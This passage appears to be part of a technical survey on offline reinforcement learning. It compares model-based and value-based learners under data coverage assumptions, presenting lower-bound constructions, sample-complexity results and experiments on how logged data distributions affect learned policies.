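Without the push, the cart's next speed averages a · speed. The log contains only speeds of 0.1 and −0.1, and the policy runs at 3, so κ is 900. If the true average can depart from a straight line by up to 0.01, two different environments can have the same averages at the logged speeds. In the first, the average is exactly linear with slope a + 0.1. In the second, the slope is a, and the cart gains an extra 0.01 in its direction of motion. At speed 3, their averages are 3a + 0.30 and 3a + 0.01. Any learner, with any amount of such data, is therefore off by at least 0.145 in one of them, more than 14 times the allowed departure from a straight line.

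Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study regression in which some function in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere. Least squares can still have a squared error of nearly C · ε² on a new distribution, where C is the density ratio between the new distribution and the training data. This error doesn't shrink with more data. They call the effect misspecification amplification.

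Their construction also works for transition models. Suppose the true slip probability is 0.5 everywhere. Candidate A puts it at 0.51 everywhere. Candidate B is exactly right except in a region that supplies 1 percent of the data, where it puts the probability at 0.599. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects B, because its average Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.00019997 and A's is 0.00020004. For a policy that stays in the region, B's error is 0.099, while A's is only 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the simulation lemma's upper bound on the error in the policy's value is therefore 8.9 under B, compared with 0.9 under A, and the largest possible value is 10.

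Amortila and colleagues avoid the amplification by comparing any two candidates only at points where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. A and B differ by that much only in the rare region, and A is closer to the truth there. The squared error is at most 17ε² plus a term that shrinks with more data. They apply the method to Chen and Jiang's value-function algorithm, where it removes a factor of √C from the part of the loss due to misspecification. The method does not appear to be computationally tractable.

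The method needs a finite density ratio. If only a coefficient defined through the function class is finite, earlier lower bounds imply an unavoidable loss of order ε times the square root of that coefficient. Those results concern value functions, but the same effect occurs with a transition model in the cart example. A log that covers the policy's own state-action pairs therefore offers some protection against a slightly wrong class, unlike one that covers only the right feature directions.

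Steier's first remedy for misspecification is a richer model class, but this raises the coefficient. If the designer gives the track two slip probabilities, one for dry floor and one for ice, the class contains the true model. It also contains models that agree on every logged record but disagree about the ice, so C_π(𝓜) is infinite for every policy that crosses the ice until the log includes records from the ice.

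## Why the same coverage does more for models than for value functions

With a realizable model class, a finite C is enough to learn a near-optimal policy. But many batch methods, such as fitted Q-iteration, search a class 𝓕 of candidate functions for the optimal value function Q* without fitting a model. For these methods, good coverage and a class that contains Q* are not enough.

### Realizability and completeness

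A value-function class 𝓕 is realizable if it contains Q*. Chen and Jiang's algorithm uses a second class, 𝓖, and requires it to be complete, meaning that it contains the Bellman update Tf of every f in 𝓕. Fitted Q-iteration uses only one class, so 𝓕 itself must be closed under the update.

A two-state example shows how value estimates can diverge without completeness. The only action leads from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 back to itself. All rewards are 0, so Q* is 0 everywhere. The function class contains only functions with value θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2. It is realizable, because θ = 0 gives Q*. The update turns such a function into 2γθ in both states, which is outside the class unless θ = 0. On data split evenly between the two states, least squares then multiplies θ by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.9, θ grows by 8 percent per sweep and goes from 0.01 to more than 1 in 60 sweeps. C is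 only 2, and more data would not prevent the divergence. Chen and Jiang note that researchers have had examples of such divergence since the 1990s, but each shows only that a particular algorithm fails, and a different algorithm might succeed on the same data.

Adding functions to 𝓕 never makes it less realizable, but it can make it incomplete. The class that contains only Q* is complete, because T leaves Q* unchanged. If we add one wrong function f, the class must also contain Tf, T(Tf), and so on to stay complete. Each update brings the function closer to Q*, so the list never repeats, and it ends only if some update reaches Q* exactly.

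Completeness also requires the function class to capture many more targets. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to a separate realizability assumption for every function in 𝓕. They argue that if a general-purpose approximator needs exponentially many functions to capture one target, it may need doubly exponentially many to capture them all. The logarithm of the class size, which appears in the sample-complexity bound, would then be exponential.

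With a realizable model class, the learner can satisfy both conditions by filling 𝓕 with the candidate models' optimal value functions and 𝓖 with the Bellman updates of those functions under each candidate model. A designer who has only value functions cannot do this, because computing the Bellman update Tf requires transition probabilities.

### The conjecture

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that a small C and a realizable 𝓕 are not enough for sample-efficient learning. They had to word the conjecture carefully because the usual proof of a lower bound constructs a family of environments that a learner can't distinguish using the data. A learner that knows the family can treat it as a model class, and then the number of samples it needs is proportional to C ln|𝓜|. Since this bound grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, a family of exponential size cannot prove the conjecture.

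To rule out model-based learners, Chen and Jiang hid each state and showed the learner only its value profile, the list of values that the functions in 𝓕 give to the state's actions. They proved that this restriction alone can't make learning hard. If every state-action pair gets a fair share of the data, a learner can merge all states with the same profile and plan in the merged model, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states and actions. A hard example therefore needs a very large number of states.

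### Planted states

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved the conjecture without hiding the states. In their environments, only the first decision matters. Action 1 leads to a state W, which gives a known reward of 3γ/8 at every later step. Action 2 leads to a random state from a hidden subset of N intermediate states. They call the states in this subset planted. A planted state leads to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or to Y, which gives no reward. The other intermediate states, which no policy can reach, lead to Z or Y.

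The environment belongs to one of two families:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

One eighth of the data comes from the starting state, half from the intermediate states in equal shares, and the rest from W, X and Y. None comes from Z, but C is still only 16 because no policy reaches Z. All intermediate states in a family have the same value, and later actions make no difference, so every policy has the same value function. The class 𝓕 needs just two functions, one per family.

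Choosing the wrong first action lowers the value by γ²/(8(1−γ)), which is about 1 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. The overall frequencies don't help the learner choose because they are the same in both families. A random intermediate state leads to X with probability 1/8, to Z with probability 3/8 and to Y with probability 1/2. The learner could choose correctly if it knew the reward in Z, but it doesn't know that reward in advance and the data never include it.

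The theorem holds for every number of states S ≥ 9 and every discount factor γ > ½. Any algorithm with fewer than c · S^(1/3) samples has an expected loss of at least c′/(1−γ) in some environment of the family, where c and c′ are constants. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no sample bound that depends only on C, ln|𝓕| and the horizon can hold.

A learner can succeed by collecting records until enough states repeat. Some planted states appear in the records of action 2 at the start, and if one of them also appears among the intermediate records, its next state is informative. Among n records there are about n²/(32N) such matches, and about 40 matches are enough to tell a probability of 1/4 from 1/2 with 95 percent confidence. For a million intermediate states, this takes about 36,000 records. The number of samples this construction requires therefore grows at least like the cube root of N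 and at most like its square root.

The unreachable states cause the difficulty. If the data covered only states that policies can reach, all intermediate records would come from planted states, and about 40 of them would be enough. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. C does not limit it, because extra records of unreachable states raise C only by reducing the share of records from reachable ones.

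### The price of a model class

A model-based learner gains nothing here, because the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that knows the whole family. A realizable model class needs a candidate for every planted subset. With a million intermediate states, ln|𝓜| is about 693,000, while ln|𝓕| is 0.69. Multiplying each by C gives about 11 million for models and 11 for value functions. Only the bound for models is valid, and it grows in proportion to the number of states.

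Completeness requires a similarly large function class. Applying the update of a family 2 environment to family 1's value function gives γ/(2(1−γ)) in planted states and γ/(6(1−γ)) in unplanted ones. This result depends on the planted subset, so 𝓖 must also contain a function for every possible subset.

A model class helps when the designer knows something about the transitions. Suppose the intermediate states are patients with 30 yes-or-no findings, so N is about a billion. The designer knows that one finding determines which patients are planted in family 1, and a combination of two findings does so in family 2. This leaves 1,800 candidate models, and maximum likelihood picks the right family with 95 percent confidence from fewer than 200 records. A learner that lacks this knowledge and waits for matches needs about 1.2 million records. The designer can't express the knowledge through 𝓕,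 because both functions in 𝓕 are constant across the intermediate states.

### Admissible data and deterministic environments

Foster and colleagues' second theorem removes the unreachable states. The data now come from a mixture of distributions that policies produce. In place of Z there is another layer of planted and unplanted states, and the construction repeats this several times. Policies reach the final Z with a probability that roughly halves with each layer, so the data can contain almost no records of Z without making C large. Up to a constant, the number of samples needed is at least the smallest of

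S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)).

The middle term is 4 at C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, and about a million at C = 640. The theorem therefore rules out a polynomial guarantee, but not efficient learning from policy-generated data when C is small.

All of these environments must have random transitions, because models lose this advantage in deterministic ones. There, the recorded next state is the only possible one, so a learner can compare f(s, a) directly with the reward plus γ max f(s′, a′). Chen and Jiang's algorithm then needs only a realizable 𝓕 and a finite C.

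### Learning from realizability alone

Xie and Jiang had already shown in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* that a realizable 𝓕 is enough under a stricter coverage condition. Every action must have probability at least 1/C_A in every state under the data distribution, and no transition probability P(s′ | s, a) or starting probability of s′ may exceed C_S · μ(s′). The bound on transitions is Munos's one-step coefficient.

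The Batch Value-Function Tournament algorithm compares candidate value functions in pairs. For f and f′, it rounds the values of both functions and groups the state-action pairs on which both rounded values agree. It then applies an approximate Bellman update that averages over each group and measures how much f changes. If f′ is Q*, the groups can represent Q*, and only functions close to Q* change little. Each candidate's score is its largest change over all pairings, and the algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest score. Q* gets a low score because it changes little in every pairing. Any candidate far from Q* gets a high score because it is eventually paired with Q*.

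Comparing the functions in pairs keeps the number of groups small, at most k² per pair when each function takes k rounded values. Grouping by all the functions at once could produce k^|𝓕| groups.

For a loss of at most ε · V_max, the algorithm needs on the order of

(C_S C_A)² ln(|𝓕|/δ) / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. This squares the coefficient, the accuracy term and the horizon term in Chen and Jiang's bound for models. With a coefficient of 100, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the difference is a factor of 100 million, apart from constants and the sizes of the classes.

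This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the planted-state data violate the strict condition. Unplanted states lead to Z with probability at least ½, but μ(Z) = 0, so the one-step coefficient is infinite. C is still 16 because it ignores transitions out of states that no policy reaches. Data with a moderate one-step coefficient would have to include Z, and one record from Z would be enough to tell whether its reward is 1/3 or 1.

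### State aggregation and whole trajectories

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) explains both results with one coefficient. It studies policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a given policy. The paper groups together state-action pairs that no function in 𝓕 distinguishes, then averages the true transitions over each group, weighted by μ, to define a smaller, aggregated model. The number of samples needed depends on coverage in this aggregated model, not in the true environment.

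In the planted-state example, all intermediate states fall into one group, which leads to Z with probability 3/8. In the aggregated model, a policy that takes action 2 therefore reaches Z, which has probability zero under μ, so the aggregated coefficient is infinite although C is 16. Jia and colleagues construct other environments in which the ordinary coefficient grows no faster than H³ but the aggregated one grows exponentially with H, even though the data come from running a policy.

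Foster and colleagues asked whether data made up of whole trajectories could avoid their lower bounds. Whole trajectories do help in the planted-state example, because every trajectory that begins with action 2 passes through a planted state. But Jia and colleagues prove that they don't help in general. If the only guarantee about 𝓕 is that it contains the value function of the policy under evaluation, the number of trajectories needed can still be exponential in H.

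Trajectories do help under a stronger assumption. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvari, 2024) assumes that the value function of every policy is linear in d known features. This doesn't imply completeness. In a state where all actions are equally good, the features may be the same for actions with different rewards and next states, so a linear function can't represent the Bellman update of an arbitrary function.

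Their learner skips states where the choice of action hardly matters. It adds up the recorded rewards until the trajectory reaches a state where the choice does matter, and uses its value estimate only there. Completeness holds for this modified update, but the learner needs consecutive records to compute the update. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, improve the bound to about C³H⁷d³/ε² trajectories and prove a bound of C⁵H⁷d³/ε² for policy evaluation when the learner knows the logging policy. The learner has to search over possible rules for which states to skip, and Tkachuk et al. know of no computationally efficient way to find a good policy with this method.

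### Coverage of the optimal policy only

Completeness closes the gap between value functions and models under full coverage, but not under partial coverage. A pessimistic planner with a realizable model class needs the data to cover only the policy it competes with. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that this coverage is not enough for value functions, even if 𝓕 is realizable and complete.

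In their example, the learner first chooses between actions u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and leads to a random state in group A. Every state in B leads to a final state where action z gives a reward of 1. Every state in A leads to a final state where z gives 0, one of the actions x and y gives 1, and the other gives −2. The data contain u and v equally often but never x or y.

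All states in both groups have an optimal value of 1, so 𝓕 needs only four functions, and these satisfy completeness too. The optimal policy goes through B and takes z, which the data cover well. But if the learner cannot tell whether u or v leads to B, it can do no better in the worst case than guess and then take z, which loses about ½. It can find out by telling ½ from ½ + Δ, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or by waiting until the same group state appears in records of both its arrival and its departure, which takes on the order of √S. The general bound is

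n ≥ constant · (1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²)

At Δ = 0.01, the second term is 10,000. A similar bound holds when the data consist of whole trajectories, but the minimum has 2^H as a third term and is divided by a polynomial in H.

The data never contain x or y, so C is infinite and this theorem doesn't cover small C. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan cite it as ruling out policy optimization from trajectories when C is small and only Q* is realizable, but that case needs a separate argument.

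The example also exposes a limit of pessimism with value functions. A model can evaluate any policy, but an optimal value function gives only the value of the policy that is optimal for it. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions and two candidate functions:

| | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

A planner that compares the two actions by their worst values chooses x and loses at most 0.02. The usual value-based method picks the candidate whose best value is lowest, which is candidate 2, and takes its optimal action, y. If candidate 1 is true, this choice loses 1.

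Liu and colleagues also identify extra conditions that make learning possible. One is a gap between the best and second-best actions in every state. Another is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, for which they prove a rate of 1/ε², improving on the earlier 1/ε⁴. Combined with completeness, the penalty also gives the first sample-complexity guarantee beyond finite tables for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm.

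### How much more a model class assumes

Part of the advantage of models comes from the stronger assumption. Mao and colleagues show that a learner with a model class can compute any class of value functions derived from it, and so can run any algorithm that uses those functions. The best model-based learner therefore never needs more data than the best value-based learner on the same family of environments, and every lower bound for model-based learners also applies to value-based learners.

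Mao and colleagues use this principle to show that even strict coverage can be insufficient when 𝓕 contains the value function of a policy that is optimal from the starting states, but not necessarily Q*. The two can differ because such a policy may act badly in states it never visits, so Xie and Jiang's algorithm doesn't apply. In the environments Mao and colleagues construct, C is at most 16, the one-step coefficient is at most 8, and each action has probability at least ½ in the data. Yet for every sample size, there are environments in which the learner loses at least γ²/8. By the bound for model classes, ln|𝓜| must grow at least in proportion to the sample size in these environments.

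A realizable model class is harder for the designer to provide than a realizable value-function class. A realizable model class always yields a realizable value-function class of at most the same size, but a realizable value-function class does not always yield a realizable model class that small. The planted-state example has two value functions and exponentially many models. In the example of the robot that sees its position only through camera images, the images also show the weather, so a model of them has to predict the weather correctly. Q* depends only on the robot's square, so a class of functions of the square is realizable regardless of the weather.

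This class is also complete, because the robot's square and action determine its reward and the probabilities of its next square. Chen and Jiang prove that a class containing all functions constant on each group of states is complete exactly when, for each action, states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. The planted-state example doesn't meet this condition, because all intermediate states have the same value but only the planted ones lead to X. A complete class of this kind therefore needs groups that could serve as the states of an accurate model, although the designer doesn't have to know that model's transition probabilities.

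## Coverage in experiments

The bounds describe the worst environment in a family, while experiments test more ordinary environments, using neural-network models and approximate planners. But a low score can come from narrow data, an inaccurate model or a weak planner, and most experiments vary more than one of these.

### A simulated helicopter

In 2012 Ross and Bagnell tested Batch, their fit-and-plan procedure, on a helicopter simulator with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In the first task, the helicopter had to hover for 20 seconds while random forces and torques disturbed it. The learner fitted a linear model to data from one of three distributions:

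- states and actions along the desired trajectory, with small random changes to each
- flights of an expert controller
- flights of the same expert with noise added to its controls.

Batch learned to hover well with only one of the three. In a harder version, the controls took effect one step late, which a model that depends only on the current state cannot represent. Batch again did well with only one.

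An iterative method that also collected data from its own learned policies kept the helicopter hovering well with all three distributions in both versions. It used the same number of transitions as Batch, up to 5,000 without the delay and 10,000 with it. It eventually outperformed the expert, whose controller relied on a linear approximation that was accurate only near the hover position. The results were similar when the helicopter had to circle an axis four times with its nose pointing inward.

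Batch therefore failed because of where its data came from, not because it had too little. But no linear model matches this simulator exactly, so the best fit depends on which states the data contain. The experiment shows the combined effect of coverage and an imperfect model class, and a class containing the true dynamics might have done better on the same data.

### How the iterative method removes a coefficient

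In each round, the iterative method plans in its current model to obtain a policy π. It draws half of its new data from μ and half by running π, adds both to all earlier data, and refits the model.

The training distribution for the round is ρ = ½μ + ½d^π. Let e be the prediction error of the model that π was optimal for, and let π′ be any comparison policy. The loss relative to π′ is at most γ/(1−γ)² times the sum of the average errors under d^π and d^π′. Since C_π′ is at least 1,

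E_{d^π}[e] + E_{d^π′}[e] ≤ E_{d^π}[e] + C_π′ · E_μ[e] ≤ 2C_π′ · E_ρ[e]

The iterative bound doesn't include the learned policy's coefficient because half of ρ is that policy's own occupancy. If the learned policy's coefficient is 1,000 and the comparison policy's is 4, Batch's bound multiplies the training error by 1,004, while the iterative bound multiplies it by 8.

This argument has a gap. The learner fitted the model before it had data from π, so E_ρ[e] could be large in every round. Ross and Bagnell close the gap with a result from online learning. A no-regret algorithm updates its model after each round, and over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If some model in the class predicts the pooled data well, the average error over the rounds becomes small, and at least one of the learned policies is good. If no model does, the designer finds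 out that the class is inadequate. With Batch, the training error can be small even when the policy is bad.

Data from μ are still needed after the first round. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng used expert flights only in the first round and flights by its own policies after that. In the helicopter tasks, its performance improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further expert data, since the expert flights become a small fraction of the growing pool and a model can fit the pool well while ignoring them.

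### One log, several policies

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi et al., 2025) studied the same mismatch with DreamerV3, which fits a neural-network model and trains its policy entirely on trajectories generated by that model. The study compared three agents on 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots. The Active agent collects its own data by interacting with the environment. The Passive agent trains on the Active agent's complete log. The Tandem agent trains on the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order, and differs only in its random starting weights.

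The offline agents usually did worse, and their models had larger errors on the paths their policies took. In a maze task, only the Active agent reached the goal. The cells on its final path had a median of 650 visits in the log, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent's path and 37 for the Tandem agent's. The log covered the policies that the Active agent tried, but small differences in training led the other agents to policies that the log covered less well.

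Chen, Shi and colleagues then gave the offline agents a world model equivalent to the Active agent's throughout training. Performance still fell, though by varying amounts, so a less accurate fit to the log can't fully explain the drop. The Active agent's model was good enough for the policy whose data kept correcting it, but other policies could exploit errors that this data had never corrected.

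An offline agent matched the Active agent's performance when it could collect new data equal to about 6 percent of its log. It used its model's loss on its own paths to decide when to collect more, much as Ross and Bagnell's method adds data where its policy goes. Adding exploratory data to the log also helped, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough. DreamerV3 does not penalize uncertainty, so these results concern planning without pessimism.

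### Benchmark scores on narrower data

Ni and colleagues compared methods with and without pessimism on 33 standard datasets. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, fits 100 neural networks to the log and uses one of them for each imagined trajectory. It stops the trajectory if the networks' predictions differ more than they do on any logged pair, but it doesn't penalize the difference. Its policy has a memory, so it can adjust to the real environment within an episode.

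The NEUBAY experiments group datasets by how they were collected, not by a measured concentratability coefficient. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage, 3 of 15 with narrow coverage, and 5 of 11 collected by poor policies.

The table gives average scores for three simulated robots: a half-cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. A random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. D4RL and NeoRL are benchmark collections, and the policies that collected NeoRL's data are less random. The penalized version of NEUBAY lowers imagined rewards by 0.2 times the disagreement. VIPO is a pessimistic model-based method from 2025.

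| Dataset | Source of the data | NEUBAY | NEUBAY with penalty | VIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL random | Random policy | 31.9 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| D4RL medium-replay | All training data of a half-trained agent | 94.0 | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| D4RL medium-expert | Half-trained and expert policies | 115.0 | 114.1 | 113.6 |
| D4RL medium | One half-trained policy | 79.7 | 84.8 | 93.6 |
| NeoRL Low | Weak policy | 42.4 | 39.1 | 52.3 |
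| NeoRL Medium | Medium policy | 75.8 | 70.4 | 74.7 |
| NeoRL High | Strong policy | 75.9 | 70.0 | 92.9 |

In D4RL, NEUBAY falls well behind VIPO only on the medium data, which come from a single policy. But its drop from medium-replay to medium comes entirely from the hopper, where its score falls from 110.6 to 54.2. Its half-cheetah and walker scores are about seven points higher on the medium data. The medium datasets are also larger, with a million transitions each compared with 100,000 to 200,000 for medium-replay, so the comparison does not isolate coverage.

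Adding the penalty raises the hopper's score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the same data. The data therefore contained enough information for a good policy, and the low score was a planning failure. On the walker's medium data, the same penalty lowers the score from 106.4 to 77.9, so it does not suit every narrow dataset.

Across the D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averages 80.1 and VIPO 83.6, and on NeoRL they average 64.7 and 73.3. A batch learner could not count on scores this high, because Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the true environment. This is common for such benchmarks, but a learner with only logged data cannot do it.

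The gap is much larger on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. A route planner generated the logs, so they mostly follow narrow corridors. On the two datasets from the largest maze, NEUBAY scores 0.0 and 0.5, while LEQ, a pessimistic model-based method, scores 58.6 and 60.2. Since LEQ learned from the same logs, poor coverage alone can't explain NEUBAY's failure. A lack of pessimism doesn't explain it either, because adding penalties made NEUBAY worse. On the four datasets where it had any success, its average score fell from 43.2 to between 3.2 and 12.0. Ni and colleagues attribute the failures to the sparse rewards and the difficulty of modeling a robot that keeps touching the ground and walls.

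Pessimism can also reduce reward when the log comes from a poor policy. In a small test, the log contained 1,000 pulls of one slot machine arm, which paid out half the time, and none of a second arm. A strongly penalized agent always chose the known arm. NEUBAY's approach tried the other arm and returned to the known one if it paid less. This lost a little reward when the second arm was worse and gained much more when it was better. The agent had 100 pulls per episode, so it had time to use what it learned. It would not have that benefit if the choice were a single irreversible treatment.

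### Planner and model failures on the same data

Ni and colleagues also changed the planner or the model while keeping the log fixed. They first shortened the imagined trajectories, which normally ran for 64 to 512 steps on most tasks. With a limit of ten steps, the hopper's score on medium-replay data fell from 110.6 to 3.8 and the walker's from 99.3 to 15.7, although these logs have some of the best coverage in the benchmark.

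The cause is the way the planner estimates long-term value. From an imagined trajectory of H steps, it adds up the H discounted rewards and then adds

γ^H · (estimated value of the last state)

The value estimate tends to be too high where the log has little data, and without a penalty nothing corrects it. The estimate at the end of an H-step trajectory is weighted by γ^H, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.90 after ten steps and 0.08 after 256. Short trajectories therefore pass most of the overestimate back to earlier states, while long ones depend more on the model's predicted rewards. This makes much of the collapse a planning error. Better coverage would reduce it, but a different planner can avoid it with the same data.

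Generating long trajectories requires a model whose errors don't grow out of control. Ni and colleagues tested their models on recorded action sequences in 18 combinations of training and test data. Without layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal features, the largest errors exploded in 16 of the 18. The two exceptions were models fitted to medium-replay data and tested on random actions. Models fitted to narrower data also tended to break down sooner. With layer normalization, the largest errors did not explode in any combination. Coverage therefore affected the errors, but layer normalization prevented the explosions without new data or any change in C.

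### Changing the dataset on purpose

Experimenters can test coverage more cleanly by keeping the algorithm fixed and controlling the log. Santos and colleagues do this in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, using six small environments and two value-based algorithms. One is an offline version of DQN, a deep learning relative of fitted Q-iteration, and the other is the pessimistic Conservative Q-Learning. They generate logs from policies ranging from optimal to deliberately bad, and make a second version of some logs in which every state-action pair appears at least once.

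When the logs were nearly optimal and contained few other actions, DQN performed poorly and Conservative Q-Learning did well. DQN improved as the logging policy became more random, then declined in some environments when the policy became so random that it rarely found rewards. Including every state-action pair in the log at least once helped DQN in all six environments. Even with every pair in the log, both algorithms earned lower rewards as μ moved further from the occupancy of an optimal policy.

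Santos and colleagues conclude that a bounded concentratability coefficient C may not be enough for robust learning. However, their experiment only ensures that C is finite. If a state-action pair appears once in a dataset of n records, its share of the data is 1/n, and if some policy can reach the pair with certainty, C is about n. The sample-complexity bound then gives no useful guarantee at that dataset size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning fails when C is small.

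It also shows a failure that has little to do with missing information. When transitions are deterministic and there are finitely many state-action pairs, one record of each pair determines the whole transition table, so a model-based learner could fit the table and plan optimally. The value-based algorithms had the same records but fitted them by weighted regression, which gives rare records little weight.

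An example with four states, two of them terminal, shows how the weights matter when the function class is wrong. In state 1, action 1 gives a reward of 100 and usually ends the episode, while action 2 gives −10 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action 1 gives −35 and action 2 gives 30. The function class forces the value of action 1 in state 2 to be 1.25 times its value in state 1, although the true values are about −35 in state 2 and 100 in state 1.

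If the data contain the two linked pairs equally often, the fitted values of action 1 are about 22 in state 1 and 28 in state 2. The alternatives are worth 20 and 30, so the learner chooses correctly in both states, but only by a small margin. If 70 percent of the records of the linked pairs come from state 1, the fitted values rise to about 49 and 61. The learner then chooses action 1 in state 2, and the inflated value of state 2 makes action 2 look better in state 1, so both choices are wrong. The log has plenty of records of every pair in both cases, so the error comes from the function class, and the data distribution affects how large it is.

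*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) isolates the effect of data on learned models more directly. It trains the same model on two sets of robot trajectories of equal budget, one from an early version of a policy with broader behavior and the other from the final, narrower version. The model predicts the next three sets of features that a fixed encoder extracts from camera images. On both tasks, the model trained on broader data had lower error at every prediction step. The test episodes came from all stages of the policy's training, which also favored the model trained on broader data. The experiment measures prediction error, not the value of a policy planned with the model.

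The broader data included failed attempts, which can show outcomes that successful ones never reach. In a game with lava, for example, a log of successes may never show what happens when the player walks into it (*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, 2026). Adding failed episodes improved performance in some of that paper's environments. Its learner uses a language model, which can also infer the danger from a description of the game. Prior knowledge then makes up for missing data, as it does with a restricted model class. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that a learner without such knowledge needs data that include poor, medium and expert performance.

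### Can anyone measure C?

If the transition probabilities are known and the state space is small, a computer can calculate a concentratability coefficient and search for the data distribution μ that minimizes it. Santos and colleagues do this for an averaged version of the coefficient. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the policies that visit the least-covered states most often, then shifts μ toward those states. In a grid where every cell is reachable from every other, the best μ concentrated near the starting cell at low discount factors and approached a uniform distribution at high ones. In an environment where a wrong move is irreversible, the best μ did not approach a uniform distribution even at γ = 0.99.

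A batch learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't compute C. Steier notes that it can't compute the optimal policy's coefficient either. C would be infinite for most practical logs anyway, because logging policies often explore too little to cover every state-action pair, as *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. When C is infinite, it can't be used to distinguish useful narrow logs from useless ones.

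In a small environment, visit counts are the simplest substitute for concentratability. For a robot, the states and controls must first be divided into a grid of cells, and the counts depend on how fine the grid is. The hopper has 11 state variables and three controls, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ cells. A million records can reach at most one cell in 100 million. In the maze experiment, the counts along each agent's path were consistent with which agents succeeded and which failed, but Chen, Shi and colleagues had to run the policies to find those paths.

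The entropy of the log measures how evenly its records are spread and can be computed without running a policy. In the six environments that Santos and colleagues studied, logs with higher entropy tended to give higher rewards, though some with low entropy also did well. Entropy can rank logs in the opposite order from C. In the 20-position combination lock, the solving policy's log has an entropy of about 3.0 and an infinite C, while the random policy's log has an entropy of about 1.2 and a C of 21 million. Entropy gives the better ranking for learning to open the lock, but any log spread evenly over 20 pairs has the same entropy of 3.0, even if those pairs are useless for opening it.

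A learner can estimate the density ratio for one candidate policy by running the policy in the fitted model and comparing the state-action pairs it visits with those in the log. This requires estimates of both μ and the policy's occupancy, and the occupancy estimate is only as accurate as the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the policy will stay in well-covered states, the estimated ratio will be small when the true one is large. Some algorithms use only an estimate of μ. MBS-QI, from 2020, treats the value of a state-action pair as zero if its estimated probability under μ is below a threshold. This guards against missing data but does not measure how good the resulting policy will be.

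Disagreement between models is easier to compute for large problems. The learner trains several networks from different random starting weights and compares their predictions. In the slot machine test, disagreement was about ten times larger for the arm without data. On half-cheetah medium-expert data, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual prediction error was 0.80, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked all predictions correctly by error. But the correlation was below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 combinations that Ni and colleagues tested. They argue that a low correlation matters less for NEUBAY, which uses disagreement only to decide when to stop a trajectory, than for methods that subtract a penalty at every step.

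*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that such uncertainty estimates can be inaccurate and lead to poor policies. Its algorithm lowers the estimated value of state-action pairs that the model generates and raises it for pairs in the log, without using uncertainty estimates. It had the best score on 9 of 12 D4RL locomotion datasets at the time. Its average in the comparison by Ni and colleagues is 66.8, below several later methods that use disagreement.

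Disagreement among the models also can't detect an error they all share, such as assuming a single slip probability on a partly icy track. The model's loss on new data from the learned policy would reveal this error, but measuring it requires running the policy in the real environment. Randomness that no model can predict also contributes to the loss, so a high value doesn't always mean that data are missing.
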